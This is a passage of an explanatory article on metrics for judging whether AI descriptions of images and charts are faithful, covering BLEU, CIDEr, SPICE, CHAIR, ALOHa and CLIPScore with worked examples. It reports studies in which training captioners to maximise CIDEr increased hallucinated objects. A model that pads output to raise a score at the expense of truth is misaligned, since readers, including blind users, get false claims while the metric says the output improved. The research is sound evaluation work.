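# Measuring whether AI descriptions of images, charts and diagrams are factually faithful

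## What a faithful description is

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, summarise charts and diagrams, and write alt text, the short description that screen-reading software speaks in place of an image on a web page. The descriptions are usually fluent, but they can state something that the picture does not show or leave out something that the reader needs. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure these faults, but several common metrics miss false statements.

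*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a typical model as having three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model produces the text, and a fusion mechanism connects the two, so that each word depends on both the image and the words before it. Nothing in this procedure compares the finished sentence with the image. A model that has learned common patterns in captions can therefore write a likely sentence that is false for the image it was given.

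### Who relies on the descriptions

Blind and low-vision people depend on these descriptions most directly because they cannot compare them with the image. The participants interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) used generative AI most consistently to describe images and read documents, and they generally could not verify the output independently. One caught an error in a measurement only because they already knew the subject. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that people also retake the photo from a different angle, or run it through several apps and look for inconsistencies.

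Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI captioning tools about packaged products such as food and toiletries. Respondents rated how often they encountered each type of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information had the highest average rating, at 3.82, and completely made-up captions had the lowest, at 2.66. Part of that gap may exist because users notice omissions more easily than inventions. Someone who wants to know a lipstick's colour name can tell when the caption omits it, but nothing in a caption shows that a detail is invented, and more than half of the respondents rarely or never checked captions with a sighted person. Some of the errors they did catch were dangerous. One tool described canned pears as canned peaches to a respondent whose husband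 is very allergic to peaches. The same team then tested four models, current in 2025, on product photographs taken by blind people. The best model was accurate on 98% of the clear photographs and 75% of those with blur, poor framing, rotation or similar problems.

Analysts also read these descriptions. According to Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, organisations use AI readings of charts for tasks including investment decisions, risk assessment and public communication. An analyst can usually look at the chart, but much of a summary's appeal is that they don't have to.

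Developers also use generated captions in bulk to train other models. Most developers of image generators now train on synthetic captions. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled 168 million images to train an image generator and had a vision-language model write a paragraph about each. When they compared five captioning models on a smaller set of images, the choice of captioner substantially affected how well the resulting generator followed prompts. People can't proofread 168 million paragraphs, so any check on them has to be automatic.

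### Claims, and what a picture can settle

Faithfulness is the degree to which the picture supports what a description states. Evaluators usually measure it by counting claims. A claim is the smallest statement in a description that can be true or false on its own. "A red bus in the rain" contains at least three: there is a bus, the bus is red, and it is raining.

A hallucination is a claim that the picture either contradicts or does not support. For example, a photograph of people standing beside an empty bench at a bus stop contradicts the claim "a dog sits on the bench". It neither confirms nor refutes the claim "the people are on their way to work", which may well be true. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a contradiction of the source an intrinsic hallucination and an unverifiable addition an extrinsic one.

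Evaluators disagree on how to treat unverifiable claims, which makes their hallucination figures hard to compare. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training captioning models, accepts a claim only if it is true in the image and a person could physically point to what it describes, which would probably rule out the remark about work. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), another training method, does not count ambiguous claims as hallucinations and therefore presents its count as a conservative estimate. A caption full of guesses about people's jobs and moods would score badly under *BalCapRL* but could be counted as having no hallucinations under *ClaimDiff-RL*.

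Faithfulness to the picture also differs from truth about the world, which Ji and colleagues call factuality. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a bar chart about wage theft that Elavsky had made years before. Its source line misprinted "EPI", for the Economic Policy Institute, as "EPF". Both models corrected the misprint without saying so. The correction is factually right but unfaithful to the chart, and a blind reader who wanted to proofread or cite the chart would not learn of the misprint. (A description could meet both standards by reporting "EPF" and adding that it is probably a misprint for "EPI".) Conversely, a caption that repeats a wrong number from a chart is faithful but false. An evaluator who checks captions against the correct data instead of the chart will mark that caption as an error.

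A faithful description of a chart has to get the chart's values right, even when the design is misleading. Mahbub and colleagues built 1,600 charts in pairs, each pair plotting the same data once plainly and once with a single deceptive feature. When the vertical axis was inverted, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a moderate increase as a moderate decrease. The line sloped downwards on the page, but the axis labels showed that the values rose.

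### Precision and coverage: a worked example

Return to the bus stop, and suppose that someone has listed eight facts about the photograph:

- it is raining;
- three people are waiting;
- the shelter is green;
- a bicycle leans against the shelter;
- the route number on the sign is 14;
- the clock reads ten past eight;
- one person holds an umbrella;
- a notice announces that the stop is closed.

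A model writes: "Three people wait in the rain at a green shelter. A bicycle leans against the shelter, and a dog sits on the bench." For simplicity, we count this as five claims. Four are true and on the list, and the fifth is false because there is no dog in the image.

Precision is the share of the checked claims in a description that are true, here four out of five, or 80%. Coverage is the share of a fixed list of facts about the picture that the description addresses, here four out of eight, or 50%. Shortening the caption changes the two figures in different ways:

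| Caption | Claims | True claims | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| Without the dog | 4 | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Only "It is raining" | 1 | 1 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% |

Deleting the false claim raises precision without changing coverage. Precision then stays perfect even if almost all the other claims are deleted too, and an empty caption contains no hallucinations.

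The figures also depend on how the evaluator divides claims and counts covered facts. If "three people are waiting" is split into "people are waiting" and "there are three of them", the original caption has five true claims out of six, and its precision rises to 83% with the same wording. Now suppose the caption gives the route number as 41 and leaves out the dog. Precision is again 80%, but coverage is 62.5% if the description only has to address a fact and 50% if it must also get the fact right.

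An omission is a fact in the picture that the reader needs but the description leaves out. The caption misses four listed facts, but readers differ in which ones they need. Someone about to wait for a bus, for example, needs the closure notice far more than the umbrella. Plain coverage counts every fact equally, so a caption that mentioned the notice and dropped the bicycle would still score 50%.

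Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much the choice between these scores matters. In a text-only task, models explained strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data, a setting where rules can derive the complete list of relevant facts. Santillana counted a fact as covered only if the model stated it correctly. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision but covered 46% of the facts, and it ranked last of six models by the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. It led the next model in precision only slightly (0.887 against 0.886), so the comparison with the top-ranked model is more informative. That model, claude-sonnet-4-6, had the lowest precision of the six (0.815) but covered 84% of the facts. When Santillana told five models to state every fact that the data supported, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

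### The two directions of checking

Evaluators measure precision and coverage with opposite procedures. To find hallucinations, an evaluator splits the description into claims and looks for each one in the picture. This does not show what the description left out. To find omissions, an evaluator takes a fixed checklist of facts or questions about the picture and looks for each item in the description. This misses false claims about anything not on the checklist, such as the dog on the bench.

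It is easy to confuse omission with hallucination. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) discusses an existing test in which a judge model (an AI model that scores or checks another model's description) receives one object label, such as "stain", and decides whether the caption mentions it. A "no" means that the caption omitted the object. Using these scores to measure hallucination would favour wordy models, since a longer caption mentions more objects, whether or not they are in the image. The paper uses the scores only for coverage and measures precision separately.

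*ClaimDiff-RL* also counts hallucinated claims and missing facts separately, so that very short captions do not look better than they are. It uses counts because a rate can hide how many errors a long description contains. A description with one false claim in ten and a description with five in fifty both have a precision of 90%, but the second gives its reader five false claims instead of one.

Either direction needs some source of truth. Many evaluators compare the generated description with a reference caption, which people have usually written or checked. Reference captions are never complete, so a claim missing from the reference may still be true of the picture. For this reason, the judge model in *ClaimDiff-RL* checks the image before counting such a claim as a hallucination. Judge models also make mistakes. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025),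 a review of metrics for generated text, reports that judge models may give high marks to polished or wordy text that is factually wrong.

### What correlation and agreement figures mean

Every metric can err, so researchers test the metrics too. This is called meta-evaluation, and it usually means comparing a metric's scores with human judgments of the same descriptions. The result is often a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and a few extreme scores can sway it. Kendall's tau depends only on order. It is the share of description pairs that the metric and the people rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.33 means that they rank about two pairs in three the same way.

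A high correlation shows that the metric's scores tended to rise and fall with people's ratings of the descriptions in the test. It does not show that the metric detects false claims, because the raters may have rewarded fluency or detail and the metric may respond to the same qualities. The correlation may also differ for other pictures or newer models.

In a study of machine translation, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) compared 26 metrics, including one that was deliberately denied access to the original text. That metric came sixth on a widely used measure of rank agreement with human judgments. Something similar happens with captions. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) reports a judge model with a tau of 0.335 on one test set, above the 0.311 of the human comparison, but in one example the judge overrated a plausible caption that did not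 describe the scene. Other metrics in the study tended to rank fluent captions high even when they named the wrong animal, action or number of people.

Results also depend on whether a study compares single captions or whole models. In *CapArena* (2025), the crude rule of preferring the longer caption agreed fairly well with people on individual captions but did notably worse at ranking the models that wrote them, because it consistently favoured some models.

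Agreement is stricter than correlation. If a judge model gives every caption exactly two points more than a person does, their scores correlate perfectly but never agree. For yes-or-no decisions, the simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but some of those matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each of them answers "abnormal", they would agree on 52% by chance alone, so kappa is 0.69.

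*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) warns against comparing kappa values across studies, because kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. Raw percentage agreement also depends on this, which makes it misleading for captions, where most claims are usually true. If 95 of 100 claims are true and a judge model marks all 100 as true, it agrees with an accurate human checker on 95% of them, but its kappa is 0 and it has found none of the five hallucinations.

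## Word overlap with reference captions: the 2018 object hallucination study

The oldest automatic metrics for captions compare a generated caption with reference captions of the same image. Much of this work uses COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues had crowd workers write five reference captions for each image, with instructions to describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details. They also set up a server that scored captioning models with several metrics, including BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr. Another metric, SPICE, followed in 2016. None of these four metrics takes the image as an input, so they can only measure how closely a caption resembles the reference captions.

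### BLEU and METEOR

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and computes a precision for each length from one word to four. This is a precision of wording: an n-gram counts as correct if a reference contains it, whether or not it is true of the image. A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs in a single reference. In an example from Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, a caption that reads "The The The" gets credit for one "The" if no reference has more than one. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty b for short captions:

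BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If the captions are longer than the references, b is 1. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where c is the length of the captions and r is the length of the references. Evaluators normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the score, because a single caption often shares no four-word sequence with any reference and would score zero.

The bus stop example can show how much a false object lowers a caption's score. For this calculation, its only reference caption is "Three people wait in the rain at a shelter with a bicycle", which has 12 words and 11 word pairs. The captions below also have 12 words each, so b is 1. BLEU-2 is the version of the score that counts only single words and word pairs.

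| Caption | True? | Words matched | Word pairs matched | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people stand in the rain at a shelter with a bicycle | Yes | 11 of 12 (92%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 0.87 |
| Three people stand in the rain at a shelter with a dog | No | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 0.78 |
| Three people wait in the rain at a shelter with a dog | No | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 11 (91%) | 0.91 |
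| On a wet day a small group waits beside a parked bike | Yes | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0 of 11 (0%) | 0 |

Replacing the bicycle with a dog removes one matching word and one matching word pair, which lowers each precision by about nine percentage points. Writing "stand" instead of "wait" removes one matching word and two matching pairs, although it introduces no error. As a result, the third caption scores higher than the first despite its invented dog, and the last caption scores zero even though it is true.

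Additional references help with this last problem because they offer more phrasings to match. When the COCO team scored human-written captions against five others each, the average BLEU-4 was 0.217. Against 40 others each, on a subset of the images, the average was 0.471, though the captions were presumably no more accurate.

METEOR allows more variation in wording. It aligns the caption's words with those of a reference and accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so "waits" can match "wait" and "bike" can match "bicycle". It then combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's words that the caption matches, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered. The looser matching would help the fourth caption, but the dog in the third would still count as only one unmatched word.

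### CIDEr

Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr specifically for captions. It gives each n-gram a weight:

weight = (its share of the n-grams in the sentence) × log(number of images ÷ number of images whose references contain it)

A word such as "a", which occurs in the references of nearly every image, gets a weight near zero. A word that occurs for one image in a hundred gets a large one. Each sentence then becomes a list of weights, or vector, g, and CIDEr takes the cosine between the caption c and each of the m references s:

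CIDErₙ = (1/m) × Σ [g(c) · g(s)] ÷ [‖g(c)‖ × ‖g(s)‖]

The final score averages this over n-grams of one to four words. The COCO server uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which also penalises differences in length and limits the credit for repetition. CIDEr-D multiplies the result by ten, so scores can exceed 1, and papers usually multiply them by a further hundred.

The weights make CIDEr more sensitive to objects than BLEU, but correct words can still offset false ones in the cosine. Suppose that only single words count, that all informative words have equal weight, and that a reference contains three of them: "rain", "shelter" and "bicycle". A caption that names the rain, the shelter and a dog has a cosine of 2/3, or 0.67. A caption that names only the rain has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58. The caption with the invented dog scores higher because it matches one more word.

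The original test of CIDEr could not have exposed this, because raters saw only sentences. They chose which of two was more similar to a third, and some remarked that they had been imagining the scene. With 48 references per image, CIDEr picked the same winner as the raters in 84% of pairs. This supports its use for what Vedantam and colleagues intended, which was to measure how typical a caption is of what people write. They note that the captions people like best are often not the most typical. Current models can also write captions that are more typical than people's. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025), a survey of caption metrics, reports a CIDEr score of 146.0 for a version of BLIP-2 trained on COCO captions and 87.6 for human captions.

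### SPICE

SPICE compares something closer to claims. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, pointed out that "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" share a five-word run although they describe very different images. Their metric therefore parses each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. The first caption yields six items:

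- objects: girl, court;
- attributes: girl is young, girl is standing, court is tennis;
- relation: girl is on top of court.

SPICE pools the items from all the references and compares them with the items from the generated caption, counting synonyms listed in a dictionary database as matches. A relation matches only if both objects and the link between them match. The score is the harmonic mean of precision (matched items ÷ items in the caption) and recall (matched items ÷ items in the references).

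This removes the credit for "standing on top of a", but additional true items can still outweigh a false one. If the girl caption is the only reference and a model repeats it with "with a dog" added, six of the model's eight items match, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and SPICE is 0.86. If a model writes only "A girl standing on top of a court", all four of its items match, but recall is 0.67 and SPICE is 0.80. The parser can also misread a sentence, which makes SPICE compare the wrong items. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) gives an example of such a misreading.

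The metrics do track accuracy to some extent. Anderson and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of 15 models, plus human captions, from COCO's 2015 captioning competition. When scores were averaged over each model's captions, their correlation with rated correctness was 0.89 for SPICE, 0.86 for METEOR, 0.81 for CIDEr and 0.58 for BLEU-4. Averaging cancels out much of the effect that chance differences in wording have on the scores of individual captions.

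Sarto and colleagues report a test on single captions using FOIL, a dataset that replaces one word in a correct COCO caption with a wrong one. CIDEr gave the original the higher score in 85.7% of cases, SPICE in 75.5%, METEOR in 70.1% and BLEU-4 in 66.2%. CIDEr therefore usually gives a lower score to a caption with a false word when the rest of the caption stays the same. But captions from two models rarely differ by only one word, and their scores also reflect every other difference in content and phrasing, which can outweigh the effect of the false word.

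### CHAIR: checking the objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a metric that looks only for objects that are not in the image. They called it CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

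Lower is better for both. CHAIRi is one minus precision, if the only claims checked are of the form "there is an X".

A program checks each caption by matching words. COCO's annotators had outlined and labelled 80 types of object in its photographs, such as person, dog, bench and dining table. The program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to these types, so that "player" becomes "person". It handles two-word names separately, so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. It counts any type that the caption mentions but the image's list lacks as a hallucination.

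Rohrbach and colleagues built the list for each image by combining the object labels with the objects that people mentioned in the reference captions. Neither source is complete. COCO labels dining tables, for example, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which have no label. With labels alone, a correct mention of a coffee table would count as a hallucination. The captions fill that gap but often omit objects that the labels include. When the team used only one source, the measured hallucination rates rose, and the additional cases were mostly false alarms.

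CHAIR and the older metrics can give conflicting results, as they do for one photograph of a woman on a phone. A model called Neural Baby Talk (NBT) wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph. A second model, TopDown, wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone".

| Caption | CIDEr | METEOR | SPICE | CHAIRi | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
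| With the false bench | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Without it | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

CIDEr and SPICE score the false caption clearly higher, probably because some of its extra words, such as "sitting", match the references. Only METEOR scores the correct one higher, by a small margin. CHAIR detects three objects in the first caption (person, cell phone and bench) and marks one as hallucinated.

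### What the 2018 study found

Rohrbach and colleagues ran CHAIR on the captions of models from the preceding few years. Depending on the model, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object. These rates are dated because the models were small recurrent networks, now obsolete, that wrote about nine words per caption. The comparisons between models are less dated. NBT had the lowest rate, at 7.4%, but a version of TopDown with a rate of 8.3% had a higher CIDEr score (113.7 versus 105.1).

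The errors followed patterns in language. The most commonly hallucinated object was a dining table, often mentioned after the word "sitting", and false mentions of a sink often followed "kitchen". The team trained one model to predict words from the preceding words alone and another to predict objects from the image alone. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes the language-only model would make. For a photograph of broccoli on a plate, one captioner added "and a fork", and "fork" was the language-only model's top prediction for the last word. Hallucinations also became more common when the test images combined objects in ways that the training captions had not. TopDown's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

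Next, the team measured how well the standard metrics reveal these errors. For three models, they correlated each caption's score with whether it was free of hallucinated objects:

| Metric | FC captions | Att2In captions | TopDown captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| CIDEr | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome normally can't reach 1, so these figures somewhat understate the link. The link is still weak, and it was weakest for TopDown, which hallucinated least of the three models. The risk of hallucination at a given score could also differ between models. Among captions with SPICE scores between 10 and 20 (out of 100), TopDown's contained a hallucinated object less often than FC's. A developer therefore can't assume that a SPICE threshold limits hallucination to a known rate.

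Finally, the team had three crowd workers rate each caption from 1 to 5, using captions from five models for each of 500 images. For each image, the team correlated the average ratings with each metric's scores across the five captions, then averaged the correlations over all the images. Adding one minus CHAIRi to a metric's score raised the average correlation from 0.282 to 0.322 for CIDEr, from 0.269 to 0.304 for METEOR and from 0.248 to 0.281 for SPICE. CHAIR evidently captures something that the other metrics miss. The gains are small, though, and the ratings measured workers' preferences, which depend only partly on whether a caption is true.

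### Training for a higher CIDEr score

The study's most important finding is that optimising a captioning model for a metric can make it hallucinate more. Developers first trained captioning models to predict the next word of human captions. Many then added a second stage, self-critical training, in which the model generates captions, a program scores them with CIDEr, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the TopDown model, this raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%. METEOR and SPICE both rose slightly, so neither reflected the increase in hallucination.

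Dai, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), using larger models trained on millions of image-text pairs. They tested the models on COCO and on NoCaps, a dataset that includes objects missing from COCO's training captions. The table gives both studies' results before and after CIDEr training.

| Model and test images | CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object |
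|---|---|---|
| LRCN, COCO | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC, COCO | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In, COCO | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown, COCO | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB, COCO | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |
| VinVL Base, COCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0% → 10.9% |
| VinVL Base, NoCaps | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2% → 32.1% |
| OFA Large, COCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9% → 8.1% |
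| OFA Large, NoCaps | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2% → 12.4% |

CIDEr rose in every row, while hallucination rose in six, stayed level in one and fell in two. The increase in hallucination was largest on unfamiliar objects, and it can also depend on how the model searches for its final wording. Att2In's 12.2% came from a search that kept five candidate sentences at each step. When Rohrbach and colleagues kept only one, the rate after CIDEr training was 10.8%.

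Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalise hallucinated objects enough, and the simplified example with three informative words shows how that could happen. A caption that names two of the three has a cosine of 0.82. If the model adds a third object, the cosine rises to 1 if the references mention it and falls to 0.67 if they don't. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss, so adding the object raises the expected score whenever the chance of a match exceeds about 45%. A model that maximises CIDEr should therefore name some objects that are slightly more likely to be absent than present. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, OFA described a dresser correctly before CIDEr training. Afterwards it wrote "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it", but there was no mirror.

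A different training method had the opposite effect. It rewarded the captioner when a second network, trained to distinguish generated captions from human ones, classified its captions as human. The share of captions with hallucinated objects fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, while CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3. A developer who relied on CIDEr would have rejected the more faithful model, even though people had judged the two sets of captions to be of similar quality.

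### What CHAIR cannot see

CHAIR checks only whether the objects mentioned in a description are present in the image. Suppose a model describes the bus stop as "Five people wait in the sun at a red shelter, and a bicycle lies across the bench." The number of people, the weather, the colour of the shelter and the position of the bicycle are all wrong. CHAIR counts no hallucinations, because the photograph does contain a person, a bicycle and a bench. It also doesn't penalise omissions, such as leaving out the notice that the stop is closed.

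CHAIR also misses invented objects outside its 80 types, such as a guitar. Dai and colleagues explain that its synonym list maps both "poodle" and "chihuahua" to "dog", so a caption can confuse the two breeds without penalty. Matching words without their context also causes false alarms. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed "orange" from their analysis because CHAIR kept counting the colour as a fruit.

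The list of objects can be wrong, and CHAIR penalises a correct object that the list lacks. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) calls this flaw fundamental. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that rechecking COCO's validation images increased the number of labelled chairs by 61.5%, from 1,791 to 2,892, and labelled books by 177.2%. These figures overstate the damage to CHAIR, which needs only one label of each type per image and can also draw on the reference captions, but they suggest that small background objects are most likely to cause false alarms. Vo notes that researchers often also run CHAIR on human captions to estimate how much of the measured hallucination comes from faulty annotations.

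### CHAIR in 2025 and 2026

CHAIR has remained in use partly because overlap metrics fail on the long descriptions that current models write. In the tests by Sarto and colleagues, the 2023 vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 had a CIDEr score of 69.6 when its captions averaged 14.5 words and 0.3 when they averaged 49.5. The length penalty in CIDEr-D would explain most of that fall, because it reduces the score of a 50-word caption to less than a billionth of its value when the reference has ten words, however accurate the caption is.

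CHAIR has no such penalty, and most papers that use it follow nearly the same procedure. *MaskCD* (2025), *Focus Matters* (2026) and *SAGE* (2026), which all propose ways to reduce hallucination, each take 500 images from COCO's 2014 validation set and use the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." Because the descriptions are detailed, the per-sentence rates are much higher than those of 2018. *Not Blind but Silenced* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.3% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucinated object without the paper's method and 40.4% with it.

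Much of the difference from 2018 is due to length, because a description with more objects has more chances to contain a false one. If every mention has an independent 6% chance of being false, a caption with two mentions contains an error 12% of the time and one with ten mentions 46% of the time. CHAIRs is therefore a fair way to compare two models only if their descriptions mention similar numbers of objects. A developer could also lower CHAIRs just by shortening the descriptions.

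Some recent papers guard against this by reporting coverage too. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) reports the descriptions' average length and their object recall, which is the share of the image's COCO object types that they mention. It also reports the harmonic mean of object recall and object precision. *SAGE* also tests on AMBER, a benchmark with its own object annotations. AMBER's Cover score measures how many of the objects in the image the description mentions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes another AMBER score, which measures how many of the mentioned objects are absent from the image but easy to imagine in the scene. That score separates guesses based on context, like the fork beside the broccoli, from other errors. Object HalBench, another current benchmark, keeps COCO's 80 object types.

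Researchers also use CHAIR to label hallucinated words when they test other detectors. Chen and colleagues did this with captions from models including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They compared several detectors that read a model's internal signals with a crude rule that treats objects mentioned later as more suspicious. Given a random hallucinated object and a random real one, the rule picked out the hallucinated one 83% of the time for LLaVA-1.5 and 74% of the time for Qwen3-VL, close to the better detectors. Rohrbach and colleagues had also found that hallucinated objects tend to come late, on average sixth in a nine-word caption. Part of the recent pattern may come from CHAIR itself, because long descriptions usually mention minor background objects last, and annotators miss those most often.

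### Wider vocabularies: NoCaps and ALOHa

Dai and colleagues extended CHAIR's vocabulary by building a new list of 139 object types for NoCaps. Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, removed the fixed list altogether. Their metric works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the visible objects from the caption and the references, along with any attributes, such as "purple shirt". An object detector adds objects that it finds in the image.
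2. A program prepares the two sets for comparison. If a reference says "white shirt", it also accepts plain "shirt", so a caption loses nothing for being general. It does not penalise objects that the caption marks as uncertain, and for "a fork or a knife" it requires only one of the two.
3. A text model scores how similar in meaning each object in the caption is to each reference object, and an algorithm pairs them to give the highest total similarity. An object with a low score is probably hallucinated. The lowest score in the caption becomes the score for the whole caption.

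Petryk and colleagues had experts mark the errors in 490 captions and tested both metrics on 400 of them. In captions with errors, ALOHa correctly identified a hallucinated item 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for CHAIR. Both figures are low partly because the experts also marked wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric is designed to find. CHAIR outperformed ALOHa on FOIL, where the false words all come from COCO's object types, by 79% to 40%. On a similar test built from NoCaps images, ALOHa scored 45% and CHAIR 14%. CHAIR is therefore still the better choice for images and errors within its vocabulary.

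ALOHa handles both unfamiliar objects and some attributes, but its similarity scores can miss errors that are close to the truth. In one example, it gave "electric guitar" a high score because a reference mentioned an acoustic guitar. It still does little to check actions and quantities, and it does not penalise omissions. It also needs good reference captions. Petryk and colleagues report that when these are sparse or missing, ALOHa does worse than CLIPScore, which compares the caption directly with the image.

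## Image-text similarity scores: tests of CLIPScore

CLIPScore measures how well a caption fits an image, without using reference captions. In *CLIPScore* (2021), Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues built it on CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match images with captions.

### How CLIP and CLIPScore work

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length, which is 512 numbers in the version that Hessel and colleagues used. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web by repeating four steps:

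1. Take a batch of N images and their N captions.
2. Compute a vector for every image and every caption.
3. Compute the cosine between each image vector and each caption vector, which gives N × N values.
4. Adjust both networks so that the cosines of the N true pairs rise and those of the mismatched pairs fall.

For an image with vector vᵢ and its own caption cᵢ, training reduces this quantity:

lossᵢ = −log [ e^(cos(vᵢ, cᵢ)/t) ÷ Σⱼ e^(cos(vᵢ, cⱼ)/t) ]

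The sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and t is a constant that sharpens the differences between their cosines. The loss is small when the image's own caption has a much higher cosine than the others. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the images.

CLIPScore uses the trained networks unchanged. A program puts the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, computes the caption vector c and the image vector v, and rescales their cosine:

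CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues mostly observed cosines between 0 and 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads the scores from 0 to about 1. A score of 0.75 therefore means a cosine of 0.30, not that 75% of the caption is true.

If reference captions exist, RefCLIPScore can include them. It is the harmonic mean of the CLIPScore, a, and the highest cosine between the caption and any reference, b:

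RefCLIPScore = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

A caption with a CLIPScore of 0.75 and a best reference cosine of 0.85 would get 0.80.

### What a single vector can lose

CLIP is trained only to tell an image's own caption from the other captions in the batch. If the image shows a red bus beside a green shelter and the other captions describe a dog, a kitchen and a football match, a vector that records little more than "bus, shelter, red, green" is enough to pick out the right caption. CLIP would have to record which object is red only if the batch also contained "a green bus beside a red shelter", and random batches almost never contain such a close alternative. The same applies to word order, number ("three people" or "four people") and negation ("a bus" or "no bus"). The vector may still carry some of this information, but training does little to preserve it.

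*SPECS* (2025) reports CLIP's results on ARO, a test in which a model has to choose between a correct caption and one with the same words rearranged. CLIP chose correctly in 60% of cases when the rearrangement changed a relation between objects and in 64% when it changed their attributes. Guessing would give 50%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained with rearranged captions as extra wrong answers, reached 71% and 81%. NegCLIP also produces a single vector per caption, so much of CLIP's weakness comes from its training.

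CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit usually falls well before the 77th word. A program has to truncate a longer description or split it up. If it truncates the text, a false claim near the end of a 120-word description has no effect on the score. This matters because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description.

### The evidence in CLIPScore's favour

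Hessel and colleagues compared CLIPScore with older metrics on two sets of human ratings. In Flickr8K-Expert, raters scored captions from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). Composite contains 12,000 ratings of captions for images from three datasets. They also ran the FOIL test, in which a metric should give a correct caption a higher score than a copy with one wrong noun.

| Metric | Flickr8K-Expert (Kendall's tau) | Composite (Kendall's tau) | FOIL, one reference | FOIL, four references |
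|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.308 | 0.306 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| CIDEr | 0.439 | 0.377 | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| SPICE | 0.449 | 0.403 | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 0.512 | 0.538 | 87.2% | 87.2% |
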